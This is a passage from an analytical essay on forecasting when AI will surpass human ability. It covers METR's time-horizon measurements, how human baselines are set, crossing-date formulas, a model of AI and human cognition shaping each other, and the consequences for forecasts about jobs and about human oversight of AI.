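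The phrase about 2025 fixes the human baseline at that year's level, so later changes in people can't make the forecast wrong. But 72.7 per cent of the experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems over the next 20 years. If they are right, a machine could meet the definition in 2050 and still do worse than the professionals of 2050. Many professionals were already using AI by 2025, so the baseline includes some help from it, though nobody knows how much.

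### Human times and expert scores

METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. For Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the first step was to time skilled people on most of 170 tasks. They then fitted the formula

chance of success = σ(β × (ln *h* − ln *t*)),

where *t* is how long the task takes people, *h* is the model's "time horizon", β is how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half at zero. A model with a horizon of one hour therefore succeeds half the time on tasks that take people an hour. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If that continues, it will reach a working month of 167 hours between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

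METR's rules on AI use differed between tasks. For the largest group of tasks longer than a minute, it recorded people's screens and discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. For a smaller group of eight-hour research problems, people could use AI, which Kwa and colleagues warn may have raised the human scores. The baseline therefore includes some people who could use AI, though most of the completion times come from people working without it.

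If METR timed its human participants again with AI help, and AI halved every time, every model's horizon would halve too. The forecast date for a one-month horizon would then slip by one doubling time, about seven months. With the 18 per cent saving that METR estimated for returning developers in its late-2025 trial, the date would slip by two months. Ordinary choices of method have effects of similar size. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a single modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

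Whose times METR uses matters more. On a handful of problems from one of METR's own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. If that ratio held for every task, measuring in maintainers' time would delay the one-month date by 1.3 to 2.4 years. The contractors had general skill but didn't know the project, and familiarity with a project has nothing to do with AI or any change in human minds.

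A long horizon also doesn't show by itself that a model has surpassed people. When Kwa and colleagues applied the same formula to the people they had timed, the human horizon was only about 1.5 hours, shorter than the 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. They considered the human figure artificially low because the pay encouraged people to abandon hard tasks quickly. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that no fixed horizon counts as human level and that a model should have to match people's reliability at every task length.

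Researchers still use old measurements of how long tasks take people. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how much models can do without writing out their reasoning, takes its human times from an earlier METR collection of 563 attempts by 140 people. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its enlarged set, and estimated the rest. New times without AI are becoming hard to collect because more developers now refuse to work without it, as METR (2026) found when recruiting for its second trial.

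Benchmark designers usually forbid AI too. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks relevant to biosecurity, told its human experts not to use AI and asked those hired through a freelancing site to let software capture their screens. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) gave 60 hard search questions to four native Korean speakers, who could use any conventional search engine but no chatbots and had 30 minutes per question. They ran out of time without an answer on 44 of the 60.

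Both benchmarks measure what people can do with the internet but without AI, which is roughly how professionals worked in 2021. As fewer people work that way, the comparison applies to fewer workers. New human baselines may also be lower, because people who normally use AI may be out of practice at searching or programming without it. Keeping the old baseline avoids this problem, but over time it will describe what people used to be able to do.

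### How the crossing date moves

The earlier formula for the crossing date, *T* = ln *R* / (*m* − *h*), shows how much these choices matter. Here *T* is the wait in years, *R* is people's initial lead, and *h* and *m* are the growth rates of human and machine ability. The formula works only on a scale where "twice as good" has a meaning, such as tasks completed per hour, so it can't be used with IQ scores. If people start 100 times ahead and machines double their ability every year, ln *R* is 4.605 and *m* is ln 2, or 0.693. If human ability is constant, machines catch up after 4.605/0.693 = 6.6 years. If it grows by 10 per cent a year, *h* is ln 1.1, or 0.095, and the wait is 7.7 years.

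These cases assume that only machines affect people. The last column of the table shows the results for two-way coupling if half of machine progress depends on human ability. Machines then grow at a rate of 0.693 × (0.5 + 0.5*H*), where *H* is human ability relative to today's.

| Human ability | Years to crossing, machine progress independent of people | Years to crossing, half of machine progress dependent on people |
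|---|---|---|
| Falls by 5% a year | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Stays constant | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Grows by 10% a year | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Doubles every two years | 13.3 | 5.0 |
| Doubles every year | Never | 3.7 |

All these rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real group of people.

In the middle column, more capable people delay the crossing because machines have a higher level to reach. With two-way coupling, they bring it forward because they also improve the machines faster than the human level rises. A forecaster who knows only that AI makes people more capable therefore can't tell whether to move the date later or earlier.

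When human ability falls by 5 per cent a year, the two effects almost cancel, and the crossing comes only about six days later than with constant ability. A rough calculation shows when this happens. If people decline slowly at a rate *d*, their line is lower by *dT* at the crossing. Over the whole period their ability has been lower by *dT*/2 on average, so if a share *s* of machine progress depends on people, the machine line is lower by *s* × *mT* × *dT*/2. The two are equal when *s* × *mT* = 2, and since *mT* is about ln *R*, the share that balances them is

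*s* = 2 / ln *R*.

For a gap of 100, this threshold is about 43 per cent, though the exact figure is 48 per cent if the decline is as fast as 5 per cent a year. For a gap of 1,000 it is 29 per cent, so human decline is more likely to delay the crossing in long forecasts. For a gap below about 7.4, human decline always brings the crossing forward, even with complete dependence on people.

The calculation treats people as one group, but the people whose ability sets the baseline are usually not the people who drive machine progress. The baseline might be accountants or surgeons, while machine progress depends mainly on AI researchers and engineers. AI laboratories do not slow down if accountants lose skills, nor do accountants improve if researchers get more done with AI agents. When the two groups differ, a forecaster needs to project the ability of each one separately.

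Errors about machines can change the forecast just as much. If machine ability took 14 months to double instead of 12, the wait in the simplest case would grow from 6.6 to about 7.7 years, the same as if human ability grew by 10 per cent a year. With a 12-month doubling time, an initial gap of 200 instead of 100 adds exactly one year.

The same comparison can be made with the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050. The experts gave a 25 per cent chance of arrival by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Suppose a forecaster kept the experts' view of how fast machines improve, but compared machines with the professionals of the day instead of those of 2025. If human ability rose a tenth as fast as machine ability, the wait from 2026 would grow from 24 years to about 27, well inside the experts' range. If human ability rose half as fast, the date would be 2074, outside that range. The weak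 form of the independence assumption fails when human ability grows at more than about two-fifths of the machine rate, because the date then falls after 2065.

Few charts show the human line rising. One in Chaisson's *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) shows both lines rising, with the machine line rising faster. Chaisson, an astrophysicist, measured how much energy a system uses per gram each second, which he offers as a gauge of complexity, not intelligence. On his figures, hunter-gatherers use about 40,000 units and people in developed countries about two million. But most of the energy in the second figure runs cars, factories and computers, so the human line includes energy used by machines. Any chart of what people achieve with their tools has the same problem.

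### A model in which people and AI change each other

The worked cases assume steady rates. Jolakoski and colleagues instead built a model in which AI changes how people's abilities develop, and people's abilities limit how good AI can get. It describes two kinds of unaided ability, fluid (*F*, or reasoning) and crystallised (*C*, or knowledge). Without AI, they change according to

d*F*/d*t* = 8.369 − 0.2442*F* + 0.1248*C*

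d*C*/d*t* = 2.128 − 0.1551*C* + 0.1606*F*.

As in the simple model of disuse, each ability fades in proportion to its own level. Each also supports the other, because knowledge helps people reason and reasoning helps them learn. Jolakoski and colleagues chose the numbers to fit a typical adult life, in which fluid ability falls from 100 at age 20 to 88 at 60 and crystallised ability rises from 100 to 105, on a scale resembling IQ. The equations settle at about 88 and 105, the baseline for judging the effects of AI. The researchers call the ages and scores an illustration, not an estimate for any population.

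Next they add machine ability, *M*, which grows quickly until it reaches a ceiling:

*M*ₘₐₓ = *K*₀ + 0.220*F* + 0.312*C*.

*K*₀ is the part of the ceiling that doesn't depend on people. To set the other numbers, they took a 2025 AI model's results on ten kinds of mental task, left out vision and hearing, and combined the rest into a score of 52. The same method gives people a score of 96. They then assumed that the ceiling depends entirely on people, setting *K*₀ to zero and choosing the weights on *F* and *C* so that human ability alone accounts for the whole 52.

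In the model, AI affects people more as it catches up with them. If *r* is machine ability divided by human ability, the effect is *r*⁴/(1 + *r*⁴) of its maximum. That is 8 per cent at the starting ratio of 0.54 and 50 per cent when machines draw level with people. The effect can strengthen or weaken any of the four links in the human equations: the fading of each ability and the support each gives the other. The direction of each change isn't fixed in the model, and Jolakoski and colleagues tried many combinations.

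When AI changes a single link, fluid and crystallised ability always rise or fall together. The results are more varied when AI does harm and good at once. Suppose that at full strength it makes fluid ability fade faster by a fraction *n*, perhaps because people practise less, and makes reasoning build knowledge more effectively by a fraction *p*, as a good tutor might. Then:

- If *p* is less than *n*, both abilities end up below the baseline.
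- If *p* is between *n* and 1.89*n*, people know more but reason less well.
- If *p* is more than 1.89*n*, both abilities end up above the baseline.

With *n* at 0.5 and *p* at 0.25, fluid ability falls by 5.8 points and crystallised ability by 4.1. With *p* at 0.7, fluid ability falls by 2.1 points and crystallised ability rises by 3.4. With *p* at 1.2, they rise by 2.3 and 12.2 points. The 1.89 is the product of the two fading rates divided by the product of the two supporting links, and it depends only on the human equations. Better machines make the gains and losses larger but do not move the boundaries between them.

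Collapse is possible if AI severely weakens the link from reasoning to knowledge. People then learn less from thinking, know less, and so reason less well, which reduces their learning further. In the main example, AI's maximum effect is one and a half times the strength of the link, enough to reverse it. As *K*₀ rises from zero, people's abilities settle at ever lower levels until *K*₀ reaches 12. Above that, no stable state remains in which people have any knowledge. This is a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable state meets an unstable one and both vanish. Recovery from a disturbance slows as the limit approaches, which could in principle serve as a warning.

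The numbers at the tipping point give reasons for doubt. Crystallised ability is about 33 there, but elsewhere in their analysis Jolakoski and colleagues treat only scores between 40 and 140 as psychologically meaningful. Machine ability has also fallen, from 52 to 33, because its ceiling fell along with human ability. A real trained model keeps its abilities when its users lose theirs, and although human decline could slow the building of better models, it would not undo the existing ones. How much weakening causes collapse also depends on the share of people's knowledge that comes from sources other than their own reasoning. The threshold roughly doubles as that share rises from zero to 30 per cent, and data on ageing don't settle what that share is.

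The fourth outcome, oscillation, requires a stranger combination of effects. AI has to reverse the link from knowledge to reasoning, so that knowing more makes people reason worse, and also nearly stop or reverse the fading of fluid ability. People then learn, rely on what they know, reason less, forget, and start reasoning again, in a cycle of about 31 years. The change from a steady state to a repeating cycle is called a Hopf bifurcation. Fluid ability swings between 9 and 43 points, far below any normal adult score. The researchers found no cycles until they allowed AI to change the links by up to four times their original strength, and they present the cycle only as something the equations permit.

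Jolakoski and colleagues acknowledge that they did not estimate AI's effects from data, because they know of no record that follows people's abilities through several years of AI use. They also acknowledge that their model has one average person and no chance events, and that it assumes people and machines belong on a single scale. The result depends on how AI is scored. Leaving two memory tasks out of the AI score raises the starting ratio from 0.54 to 0.72, which raises AI's effect from 8 to 21 per cent of its maximum.

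The model's biggest limitation for forecasting is that it gives no crossing date. It assumes machines improve so fast that they are always at their ceiling, so it cannot show how long they take to get there. It also stops at a machine score of 100, which represents a well-educated adult, and the best AI models of 2026 are far ahead of the 2025 AI model used for the score of 52. At the calibrated human rates, people would be less than halfway to their new level after seven years, about the time the simplest worked case takes to reach its crossing. The model is useful for showing that the same AI can improve or weaken people's abilities, depending on whether it builds knowledge faster than it takes away practice. This fits the trials in which hints helped pupils more than answers did.

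### Which forecasts depend on the assumption

A forecast of when machines will surpass people depends directly on how human cognition changes, unless the forecaster ties the human baseline to a particular year. With a dated baseline, changes in human cognition don't alter the standard machines must meet, but they can still move the date by speeding up or slowing down AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power put the arrival of artificial general intelligence in the 2030s, while the latest large survey of researchers gives 2047 for machines that beat people at every task. Part of that difference comes from different definitions of the event, so forecasters who give different dates may still agree about how machines will progress.

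Forecasts about jobs depend on what a worker adds to an AI system. Suppose each AI mistake costs an employer $1,000, and a person can check a piece of work for $40 and correct half of the mistakes. The check is worth paying for while the AI gets more than 8 per cent of its work wrong. If the person is out of practice and corrects only 30 per cent of mistakes, that threshold rises to about 13 per cent. If better checking tools let the person correct 70 per cent, it falls to just under 6 per cent. If the AI's error rate starts at 20 per cent and halves every year, the out-of-practice person keeps the work for about 7 months, the first person for 16 and the person with better tools for 22. The AI improves equally fast in all three cases, so a forecaster who looks only at the AI would miss a threefold difference in how long the work lasts.

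Machine scores are therefore hard to translate into effects on jobs. METR (2026) warns that doubling a model's time horizon does not double the amount of work it can take over, because some tasks need near-perfect reliability and the remaining failures may take people longer to fix. To estimate how much a longer horizon speeds up work, researchers would have to measure how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking and doing the rest by hand. These times depend on the people as well as the model.

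A loss of skill would affect forecasts of how long people can oversee AI more than other forecasts. Besides missing errors, operators of automated processes can become worse at stepping in when something fails, according to an older study that Jolakoski and colleagues cite. Suppose people can check work up to four times as hard as what AI does now, and AI's work gets twice as hard every year. People can then keep up for two years, or about seven weeks less if their ability to check falls by 5 per cent a year. Losing skill could also slow AI progress, but when the starting gap is below 7.4 times, as it is here, the slowdown can't make up for the loss, even if all of that progress depends on the same people. Better checking tools could extend the period, provided they don't make the same mistakes as the AI they check.

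Forecasts that measure machine ability on its own scale avoid most of this. Changes in human ability don't affect how well a model predicts text, how much its computing costs, or how many of a fixed set of problems it solves. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that in a survey of predictions for 2025, the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate. Forecasters didn't have to estimate human ability to make those predictions.

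METR's time horizon belongs here too, although its unit is human time. As long as METR keeps the human time assigned to each task fixed, it doesn't matter whether people could now do the tasks faster. Similarly, METR is more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon because an error that applies equally to every task shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. An error that affects only long tasks would change the slope, and most of the long tasks have no measured human times.

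Forecasts on this scale can still be wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts and superforecasters expected the longest time horizon at 80 per cent reliability to be about three and a half hours at the end of 2026. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey had closed. METR also points out that a single assumption in the AI Futures Project's model, about how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, can move the forecast arrival of the first fully automated programmer anywhere from 2028 to 2050. Both uncertainties are about how machine capability will grow over time.

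Even a forecast that measures machine ability on its own scale, rather than against human ability, assumes something about people if they help produce the progress. A past trend reflects human researchers' contributions, so extending it assumes that those contributions will keep growing as they did or that AI will replace them.
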